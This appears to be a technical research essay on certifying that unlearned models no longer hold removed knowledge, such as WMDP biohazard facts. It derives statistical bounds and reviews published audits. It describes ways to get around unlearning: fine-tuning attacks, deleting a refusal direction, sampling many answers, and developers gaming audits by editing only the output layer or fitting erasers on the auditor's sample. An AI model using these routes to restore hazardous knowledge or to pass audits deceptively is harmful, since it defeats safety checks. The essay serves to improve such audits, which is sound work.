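The formula doesn't include the number of coordinates in the activations. A probe whose weight vector has a small norm can't memorise by scaling up its weights, however many weights it has. But the corollary covers only the Gaussian regression family, so the auditor can't apply it to logistic probes on yes/no answers.

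Such a guarantee is usually loose because it must hold even for the worst distribution that meets its conditions, and because it limits errors in both directions. For regression with squared error, *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?* (2025) proves stronger guarantees than those based on Rademacher complexity. An auditor can also get a much tighter guarantee by limiting errors in one direction, since she only needs an upper bound on the V-information.

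### One side is enough

Let f* be the best predictor in V for the whole population. (If there is no best one, a predictor as close to it as we like will do.) Nobody knows which predictor this is, but it does not depend on the sample, so its average loss on N questions is an ordinary average that settles near H_V(Y|X). Now let Ĥ be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V reaches on the sample. Ĥ is no higher than the loss of f* on the same questions. So Ĥ can exceed H_V(Y|X) only if f* was unlucky, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how unlucky it can be. If all losses lie in a range of width R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

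H_V(Y|X) ≥ Ĥ − R√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The upper bound has no complexity term. A family that memorises answers lowers Ĥ, which raises the estimate of V-information, so overfitting errs towards an overestimate, which is safe for an upper bound. The auditor therefore scores the probe on the questions she fitted it to, instead of the usual held-out questions. The held-out loss gives a lower bound on V-information, and the lowest training loss gives an upper bound.

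Suppose V contains linear probes whose weights are small enough to keep every forecast between 20% and 80%. Losses lie between 0.32 and 2.32 bits, so their range R is 2 bits. With 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.024 bits, which is still above her limit.

She can do better because a probe's savings vary little when their average is small. In this family, the variance of the best probe's saving, in bits squared, is at most 6.3 times the V-information. If the V-information were 0.02 bits, the standard deviation would be at most 0.35 bits. By Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, f* would then save at least 0.011 bits per question on 10,000 questions with 95% probability, and the best-fitting probe would save at least as much. So if the best-fitting probe on her 10,000 questions saves less than 0.011 bits per question, she can reject a V-information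 of 0.02 bits or more.

A model that lacks the knowledge must also be able to pass this test. By chance, a linear probe can save about half a nat per weight over the whole sample. With 4,096 weights and 10,000 questions, that is 0.30 bits per question, which is enough to make every model fail. If she instead uses 100 features fixed in advance, the chance saving falls to 0.007 bits per question, and a model without the knowledge can pass. To certify all 4,096 coordinates at the same limit, she would need about 175,000 questions, far more than the few thousand in WMDP.

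### How few questions could be enough

Could a cleverer test avoid the cost of complexity altogether? Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study a closely related problem. A tester receives samples and must decide whether they come from a given reference distribution, or whether some yes/no function in a class F has an average that differs from its reference average by more than ε. In an audit, each sample would be an activation with its answer, the reference would pair each activation with a coin flip, and F would contain the functions that return 1 when a guessing rule is right. Then ε is the gain in accuracy over chance. (The match isn't exact, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of activations. Bun and colleagues also consider the case where both distributions are known only from samples.)

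The complexity of F provably affects how many samples a tester needs, but perhaps less than the usual bounds suggest. If the Rademacher complexity of F for m samples from the reference is at most ε/16, about m samples plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more are enough for confidence 1 − δ. If it is above 4ε, every tester needs at least on the order of √m samples. The lower bound comes from drawing m points from the reference and splitting them randomly into halves. If F is rich enough, some function in it can tell the halves apart, so a distribution confined to one half is far from the reference. But a tester who draws many fewer than √m points from that half will probably never see the same point twice, so the points look like fresh draws from the reference.

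Polynomially many samples are enough to test against all circuits of a fixed polynomial size, because the tester only needs to estimate the average of each function in the class. But it still has to go through all of those functions, and Bun and colleagues say that some of their general testers use too much computation even though they need few samples. For a rich family, then, computation may be a bigger problem than sampling.

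For linear regression, the square-root reduction in sample size is achievable. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) shows how to estimate the share of a label's variance that the best linear predictor would explain, from far too few samples to find that predictor. If the d coordinates of the activation vector x are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the answer y is +1 or −1 equally often, this share is the squared length of the vector E[yx]. For two different questions i and j, the product yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) has this squared length as its expected value, so the auditor can estimate the share by averaging the product over all pairs, without estimating the vector itself.

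When there is no signal, the standard error of this average is about √(2d)/N. For 4,096 coordinates and her 2,000 questions, it is 4.5% of the variance. That is slightly too large, since 0.02 bits corresponds to roughly 2.8% when the signal is weak and the activations have no extreme values. With 10,000 questions the standard error falls to 0.9%, which would be small enough.

The method needs the covariance of the activations. She can estimate it by running the model on questions that no expert has answered. Kong and Valiant prove that, without any assumptions about the covariance or the length of the weights, no method can tell a perfect linear signal from pure noise with fewer than some fixed multiple of d samples. Explained variance also differs from V-information under log loss. In the earlier example with one extreme value in a million, the best linear fit explained 1% of the variance,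 while a logistic probe extracted 0.95 bits. A certificate for log loss would have to rule out such extreme values.

### Proving that the search is over

The one-sided bound requires Ĥ, the lowest loss on the sample, but training only gives the loss of some probe, which may be higher. For linear probes, the auditor can bound the gap. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) shows that the lowest log loss of a linear probe equals the largest conditional entropy among all distributions with the same activations and the same cross-moments (averages of activation times answer). The conditional entropy of any such distribution is therefore a lower bound on the loss of every linear probe.

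The argument is short. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and choose for each question i a probability qᵢ of yes such that

Σ qᵢ = Σ yᵢ and Σ qᵢxᵢ = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

A linear probe with score sᵢ = w·xᵢ + b has a loss of ln(1 + e^(sᵢ)) − yᵢsᵢ nats on question i. Because the score is linear in xᵢ, replacing every yᵢ with qᵢ leaves the total loss unchanged. Each term is then the probe's expected loss if the answer were yes with probability qᵢ, which is at least the entropy h(qᵢ). So the average loss of every linear probe is at least the average of h(qᵢ).

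For example, suppose the activation is +1 on half of the questions and −1 on the rest, and the answer is yes for 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. Setting qᵢ to 0.75 for the first group and 0.25 for the second meets both conditions. The entropy at either value is 0.8113 bits, which is therefore a lower bound on the loss. If the search stops early at w = 1, the loss is 0.8126 bits, so the auditor knows that further training would reduce it by less than 0.0014 bits. If the class means are equal and the answers balanced, setting qᵢ = ½ for every question meets the conditions, and the bound is 1 bit, consistent with the equal-means theorem.

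In practice the qᵢ come from the fitted probe's forecasts, which meet the conditions exactly only at the optimum. A small mismatch lowers the bound by at most the size of the mismatch times the length of the longest weight vector in V. An imperfect solver therefore has a limited effect on the bound when V limits the length of the weights.

The replacement step fails for a neural network because the network's score is not a linear function of a fixed list of features. The auditor can then report only that the search failed. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) treats such a failure "only as evidence about the stated protocol, never as proof of independence." More computing power would not make the one-sided bound useful, because a large network can usually fit all the training answers. Ĥ is then near zero, and the upper bound on the V-information is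 about 1 bit.

The same difficulty arises with threshold rules, which V must contain for its V-information to limit how often an extractor is right. Farnia and Tse note that finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so in general the auditor can't find the lowest loss in a family that contains all threshold rules. She can compromise by choosing the directions and thresholds before she sees the answers. Each threshold is then one more feature in a linear probe, and the dual bound still applies.

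### Erasure on one sample, leakage on the next

This assumes that the developer fixed the model before the auditor drew her questions. If he fits LEACE on her questions, the model will pass an audit that uses the one-sided bound, but it may still leak on other questions.

He and colleagues work out how much information leaks on new data after erasure. If the original signal was strong compared with the estimation error, the squared distance between the class means of the whitened activations after erasure is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser. Making the signal weaker before erasure doesn't reduce this distance. For balanced answers the squared distance is about 4d/n, so the V-information is about d/(2n) nats if the activations are roughly Gaussian. An eraser fitted on 20,000 labelled questions with 4,096 coordinates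 would leave roughly 0.14 bits for linear probes. To get below 0.02 bits, the developer would need about 150,000 questions.

### The wording of a certificate

With fresh questions, a convex family and a dual bound, the auditor can make a claim like this:

> This bound applies to the last-token activations at layer 16 of the model with these weights, on yes/no questions drawn from this question bank and labelled with the experts' answers. No linear probe on these 100 features whose forecasts stay between 20% and 80% has an expected log loss below 0.98 bits. We have 95% confidence in this bound, based on 10,000 independent questions drawn after the developer had fixed the model.

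Every term in it restricts what the certificate covers.

| Term | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|
| Model | The original weights, and any version that someone fine-tunes later |
| Layer and token | Information at other layers or earlier tokens |
| Prompt distribution | Other wordings, languages and subtopics |
| Label | Facts that the questions don't ask about, and procedures too long for a yes or no |
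| Family | Every extractor that the 100 features cannot imitate |
| Threshold | A complete leak of up to about 3% of the answers |
| Sample size | Nothing, if the questions are independent; 10,000 questions about 2,000 facts are worth closer to 2,000 |
| Confidence | Models that pass by luck, and developers who try repeatedly |

The 3% is higher than the 2% that 0.02 bits would normally allow. This is because forecasts in this family stop at 80%, so a fully revealed answer saves only 0.68 bits.

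Results can depend heavily on the prompt distribution. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measured how often image generators still produced nudity after developers had tried to suppress it, using 1,500 images per measurement and exact 95% confidence intervals. SLD, a method that steers the generator while it runs, leaked in 14.1% of cases on a standard set of prompts and 85.5% on explicit ones. RECE, which edits the weights, leaked in 1.4% of cases on both sets. ESD, which also edits the weights, went from 1.9% to 9.8%, which the paper calls stable, although it is about a fivefold increase. A narrow confidence interval on the standard prompts would not have bounded the leak rate on the explicit ones.

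The extractor family must be described just as exactly. When *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* tested linear erasers, most methods met the limit on linear leakage on the short biographies but still leaked heavily to separate linear probes within each task class. The paper therefore presents its results as comparisons at equal linear leakage, not as guarantees that a concept is gone.

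The 95% describes the test rather than the model, and means that a model at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 versions of such a model, each tested on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%, so the certificate should state the number of attempts. Testing several layers requires no such correction if the model must pass at all of them. A model at or above the limit at layer 20, for example, has at most a 5% chance of passing at that layer, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall.

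## What audits of unlearned models have recovered

The published audits that come closest to measuring V-information on unlearned models all train a probe or reuse part of a network as one. Apart from sampling noise, their results are therefore lower bounds on the information in the activations, so none could support a certificate like the one above. They are still the best evidence of what unlearning leaves behind, but they disagree about which methods leave the least.

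### Clean outputs over unchanged activations

A developer can make a model look as if it has forgotten something by editing only its last layer. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*. They took an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and froze everything except the last layer. In 6.2 seconds, they trained that layer to copy the original outputs, but with the score for one class set to minus infinity.

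They compared the edited model with five published unlearning methods, judging each by how close it came to a model retrained without the class. The edited model ranked first on a membership inference test, which tries to guess from a model's outputs whether it trained on given data, and second on how similar its output probabilities were to the retrained model's. But the edit left every activation below the last layer unchanged, so the V-information in those activations had not changed for any family of extractors.

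A theorem in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* shows that the same can happen in a language model. The model's last step is a linear map from the activation to one score per token, followed by a softmax. If moving the activation in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the softmax cancels the shift, and the output contains no information stored along that direction, although a linear probe could read it. If the shifts differ from a common one by at most ε per unit of movement, the output carries at most ε² · Var(μ) nats about the sensitive content, where μ is the average position along the direction for each value of that content. The theorem's lower bound on the information in the activation does not depend on ε. The proof assumes Gaussian noise along the direction and shows only that such a gap is possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary unlearning produces one.

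### Removed and residual bits

An auditor with both the original and the unlearned model can estimate how much of the original's information is gone. Goel and colleagues do this with partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a label into four parts: information that only the first source provides, information that only the second provides, information that either provides alone, and information that appears only when the two are combined, as when each source gives one of two signs and the label is their product. Here the sources are the two models' activations on the same text, and the label is whether the text belonged to the forget set, the data the developer wanted to remove. Goel and colleagues call the part that only the original provides "unlearned knowledge" and the part that either model provides "residual knowledge".

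To estimate the shared part, or residual knowledge, they train two logistic probes, one on each model's final layer, and penalise them for giving different predictions. The residual knowledge is the entropy of the label minus the average loss of the two probes. They subtract this from all the information in the original model's activations to get the removed part, since the two parts should add up to that total.

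They tested five unlearning methods on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their datasets, TOFU, covers 200 invented authors. A model learns about them in extra training and then has to forget some of them. The table gives the results for Llama 8B in bits, with the sums added.

| Method | Removed | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raises the loss on the forget set) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
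| Gradient difference (also keeps the loss low on other data) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO (treats the forget-set answers as dispreferred) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The residual was 0.002 bits for a model retrained without the forget set. This is a useful check because probes that had only memorised which texts were in the forget set would have scored well on the retrained model too.

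All five methods started from the same original model, so the sum should be the same in every row, but the sums differ by up to 0.26 bits. At least one must therefore be wrong by 0.13 bits or more, which exceeds RMU's whole residual. The paper does not discuss this. Its second dataset, MUSE, contains news articles and Harry Potter material, yet all fifteen of its residuals differ from their TOFU counterparts by exactly 0.01 bits, a surprisingly close match for such different texts.

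Even a perfect estimate of the residual would not give the upper bound an auditor needs. Two probes that always give the same forecast have the same loss, and the one on the unlearned model cannot beat the best probe in its family. The residual is therefore at most the V-information in the unlearned activations, and it can be much lower. Suppose the original model's activation is a single number that equals the label (+1 or −1) on half of the texts and 0 on the other half, and that unlearning swaps the two halves. On each half, one model's number is always 0, so its probe gives a constant forecast there and the other probe has to match it. The residual is zero, but an extractor can get 0.5 bits from the unlearned model. A certificate should not assume that this won't happen, even though unlearning is unlikely to move information so neatly.

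The two problems described earlier also remain. The estimate is only a lower bound, and the label is membership in the forget set, not knowledge of its contents. Using this label can also overstate what a model retains, since the model could react oddly to forgotten texts in a way that reveals their membership but not their contents.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether the residual predicts how well attacks work. One attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few harmless examples, and the other deletes a "refusal direction" from the activations while the model runs. The correlation between residual knowledge and attack success was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for deleting the refusal direction. A strong membership inference score predicted attack success less well in every comparison. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in attack success,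 so the residual is a reasonable warning sign, but an attacker may still be able to easily restore a model with a low residual.

### Retrained models as a yardstick

The retrained model scored near zero in that audit because nothing in the texts shows which authors the developer chose to forget. Forgetting a class of images is different, since a network that has never seen a truck can still tell trucks from cats to some extent. Jeon and colleagues measured this by putting a new last layer on each frozen network and training it on 2% of the data. The new layer recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images when the network had been retrained without that class, but more than 82% when the network came from any of three of the unlearning methods.

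Their Information Difference Index turns this comparison into a single number:

IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained).

Each I is the estimated information that one layer's activations provide about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class, and the sums run over the layers. The index is 0 for a model that matches the retrained one and 1 for a model as informative as the original.

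To estimate I at a given layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer and train a fresh copy of the remaining layers to match activations with labels. They call the result mutual information, but it is closer to V-information for a family of networks shaped like the remaining layers. The estimates fall from layer to layer. Jeon and colleagues explain this by a theory that trained networks discard irrelevant information, but the closure lemma gives a simpler reason. Each layer's family contains the next layer's computation followed by any network from the next layer's family, so V-information cannot rise with depth, whatever the network has learned.

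Several methods scored poorly on the index even though their outputs looked fine. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a method called CF-5 scored 10.2 on the membership inference test, close to the retrained model's 9.4, but its index was 0.70. Rankings also changed between datasets. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, SALUN's index fell from 0.94 to 0.34, while SCRUB's rose from −0.06 to 0.52. Jeon and colleagues' method, which groups the activations of the retained classes into tight clusters, scored 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet.

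A model that scores zero can still retain some of the knowledge. The index adds up signed differences, so an excess of 0.2 bits at one layer can cancel a deficit of 0.2 bits at another. Each difference is also between two lower bounds, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, make a similar comparison with linear probes. They study vertical federated learning, in which several organisations each hold part of every record. Each computes activations from its part and sends them to the organisation that holds the labels, so outsiders routinely see the activations. An auditor therefore has good reason to worry about extractors who have only the activations.

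Yu and colleagues ran seven unlearning methods on six image datasets and one text dataset. They trained a logistic probe on the second-to-last layer to recognise the forgotten class, and defined the "forgetting gap" as its accuracy minus that of the same kind of probe on a retrained model. The gap reached 15.4 percentage points. The probes' accuracy exceeded 96% on several datasets, but that figure is hard to interpret without the gap, because on a dataset with 100 equally common classes, a probe that always said "not the forgotten class" would be right on 99% of images.

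Some of this leakage was visible in the model's outputs. After ordinary fine-tuning on COVID-19 chest X-rays, the probe was right 96.2% of the time, but the model itself still recognised 91.8% of the class it was supposed to forget, so checking its outputs would have been enough to reject it. Other methods suppressed the outputs but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, boundary unlearning reduced accuracy to zero on the forgotten class and to 47.4% on the others, compared with 89.7% on the others after retraining.

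When the developer wanted to remove randomly chosen images instead of a class, the probes did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues treat this as a difference between the two kinds of forgetting. But random images have nothing in common for a linear probe to learn, so the probe might do equally badly on the original model. The result would be evidence of forgetting only if the probe had succeeded before the unlearning.

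They propose certifying a model when all of their measures are within a set tolerance of the retrained model's. This test makes sense for research on unlearning methods, but a developer who has a retrained model can release that model instead. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference when no retrained one exists. A score of zero then means only that the two models leak about equally.

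### Recovering the answers themselves

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* tried to recover answers instead of membership labels. For each layer of an unlearned model, the experimenters trained a new output matrix, initialized from the model's own, to predict the next token from that layer's activations. They trained it on 80% of the forgotten questions and used it to generate answers to the remaining 20%.

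The audit tested a different model on each of three benchmarks: a 1-billion-parameter Llama on 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors, Llama 2 7B on news from MUSE, and Zephyr 7B on the biology questions from WMDP, rewritten to ask for answers in words. One news question asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the new matrix three layers before the end produced the right year, 2005. On the biology questions, three methods cut leakage in the model's own answers almost to zero, but the new matrices still recovered substantial content from earlier layers.

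RMU had the lowest accuracy on the multiple-choice version of WMDP (31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO), and earlier linear probes had found little in its activations. But with written answers it leaked considerably more than the other two methods. The paper concludes that linear probes can miss what a generative decoder finds, but the decoder, a matrix followed by a softmax, is itself a log-linear probe with one output per token in the vocabulary. The main differences from the earlier probes were that the label was a whole answer instead of one of four letters, and that the activations came from every position in the answer. An auditor could therefore miss this leak even if the chosen family of extractors was not too simple.

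The experiment has no retrained model for comparison, so it cannot show how much of an answer came from the activations and how much from the new matrix. For Llama 2 7B, that matrix has 131 million weights, and 80 question–answer pairs were enough to train it in the news task. In TOFU, questions about one author could fall on both sides of the split unless the experimenters kept authors together. Starting from the model's own matrix and stopping training early would limit memorisation but not rule it out.

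Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the original model as the reader instead of training one. They give it a question together with its correct answer. At one layer, they replace its activations at the positions that predict the answer with the unlearned model's activations on the same text, and the original model's later layers finish the computation. If the unlearned model's activations still carry the knowledge, the log-probability of the correct answer barely falls.

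The later layers might supply some of the answer themselves, so Lee and colleagues repeat the procedure with a model trained without the forget set. This measures how far the log-probability falls when the knowledge is absent. At each layer where this fall exceeds 0.05, they divide the unlearned model's fall by it and clip the ratio to between 0 and 1. The Unlearning Depth Score is the average of these ratios, weighted by the retrained model's fall at each layer. It is 0 when the knowledge is intact and 1 when it is as absent as in the retrained model.

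The Unlearning Depth Score uses a single predictor as its reader, so it can miss information that another reader would find. But it works better on activations that unlearning has shifted than the "logit lens" does, which applies a model's own output matrix to an earlier layer. For one question with the answer "historical fiction", a logit-lens version of the score was 0.80, which suggests that the knowledge was mostly gone, while the Unlearning Depth Score was 0.21.

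Lee and colleagues tested the score on 60 models, half of which had trained on the forget set. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, meaning that it misordered about 3% of the possible pairs with one model from each group. The best cut-off was 0.77. All 60 were versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU, and they came from ordinary training, with no developer trying to defeat the score.

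The score also depended heavily on the kind of question. One model had learned to answer "I don't know" to everything about the forgotten authors. Its average score was 0.62 on 21 yes/no questions, below 0.05 on names, titles, biographical details and descriptions, and 0.08 over all 361 questions. An auditor with only yes/no questions, like the one in the virology example, would have concluded that more than half of the knowledge was gone.

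These audits reached different verdicts on RMU.

| Audit | Model and data | Reader | Result for RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Llama 8B, invented authors | Logistic probes on the final layer | 0.08 bits left, the least of five methods |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 1B, invented authors | Later layers of the original model | Score of 0.67, below the cut-off of 0.77 |
| *Do LLMs Really Forget?* | Zephyr 7B, biological hazards | A new output matrix at each layer | More leakage than NPO and SimNPO |

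The models, data and settings all differ, so the readers probably don't explain all of the disagreement. Still, a developer who wanted to present RMU favourably could truthfully report only the first audit's result.

### Extractors who change the prompt

Each of these numbers is an average over the activations from a particular set of prompts, and an extractor who has the model can use other prompts that produce other activations. For example, the model unlearned with RMU did not give the Challenger facts in response to direct questions but did in response to indirect ones. Averaging over many wordings can hide a single wording that recovers the answer, just as averaging over questions can hide one whose answer leaks completely, and the extractor needs to find only that one wording.

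Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested unlearned image classifiers on slightly altered images from the forget set. They use "residual knowledge" for cases where the unlearned model still recognises such an image and a retrained model does not, rather than for shared bits. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed it under changes with a norm of about 0.03, which people would hardly notice. Two separately trained networks will disagree about some altered images anyway, so the figure matters only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between two retrained models.

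Hsu and colleagues also prove that such disagreement is inevitable for high-dimensional inputs, even when the unlearning is certified as (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining. This means that for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is within a factor of e^ε of the probability for retraining, apart from a small allowance δ. The result is weaker than "inevitable" suggests, because the proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and the probability of disagreement it guarantees is at most about 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 3 in 100,000, which cannot explain the 7%.

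The certificate applies to the model's weights, and Hsu and colleagues note that it still holds after any processing of the model. Unlike a bound on V-information, it therefore also covers extractors who choose their own prompts or continue training. Nobody knows how to provide a certificate strong enough to be useful for large neural networks, which is why auditors turned to activations.

An extractor can also sample many answers to the same question. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* compares a model's single most likely answer with the best of 64 sampled ones. After unlearning with NPO, the most likely answer was right for 18.6% of TOFU questions, and the best of 64 was right for 75.9%. With RMU, accuracy rose from 17.4% to 96.7%, higher than the original model's 84.3%. Unlearning cannot have taught the model new facts, so some of these correct answers must be lucky guesses, but we can't tell how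 many without a retrained model's score.

### Extractors who retrain the model

Fine-tuning is the most serious of these attacks because it can restore facts that the extractor does not have. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. This recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on knowledge from their original training. The facts in TOFU and in the MUSE news task, like the random birthdays, came from a short extra phase of training, so the audits on those datasets may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

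*Do LLMs Really Forget?* also retrained its models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of news articles matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 56.3.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SAM (NPO with a defence against retraining) | 0.0 | 41.3 |
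| PARS (NPO with training against decoders) | 0.9 | 26.8 |

After retraining, the models from two unlearning methods scored higher than the original model, so part of the increase must be new learning. This is unsurprising because the test included the articles used for retraining. Deeb and Roger's design gives better evidence of recovery because it tests different facts from those used for retraining.

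The paper proposes PARS, which trains decoders on several layers to recover the forgotten text and changes the model to make them fail. The paper states that verbatim recall after retraining was 61% lower with PARS than with SAM, but the scores in its table give 35%. On TOFU, PARS and plain NPO both scored 20.4 after retraining. So training against decoders made the news articles harder to recover without removing them.

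A bound on the old activations covers an extractor who retrains only the last layer, as Jeon and colleagues did with 2% of the data. The new outputs are then log-linear functions of the old activations, so they belong to the linear family. This no longer holds once the extractor changes earlier layers. The closure lemma would then require V to contain a step that turns the old activation for a question into the one the retrained model computes, and nothing guarantees that it does.

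In the worst case, the model's activations before fine-tuning contain no information about the removed facts. Suppose an experimenter teaches a model random birthdays, and the units that write the years into the activations fire only above a shared threshold. Unlearning raises the threshold until they never fire. No activation at any layer then depends on the birthdays, so the V-information is zero for every family, as it is for a model that never saw them. But the weights still contain every year. Fine-tuning on a few names lowers the threshold, because that reduces the loss on those names, and this also restores the years for all the other names.

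A richer predictive family does not give a useful bound on what retraining can recover. Activations generally determine the question, so a large enough circuit could reconstruct the question and run the retrained model on it. But a family that contains this circuit also contains a circuit that runs a model trained on virology textbooks, so every audited model would fail. The auditor therefore has to exclude such circuits, and the bound then does not cover retraining.

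Lee and colleagues suggest that their score could replace retraining tests, because it changes little when someone fine-tunes a model for one epoch on the forget set. This stability is useful when comparing methods, but it doesn't show that a model with a high score will resist an attack. An auditor could instead fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts and measure the new activations on the others. The result would apply only to that retraining, and an extractor could use different facts or train for longer.
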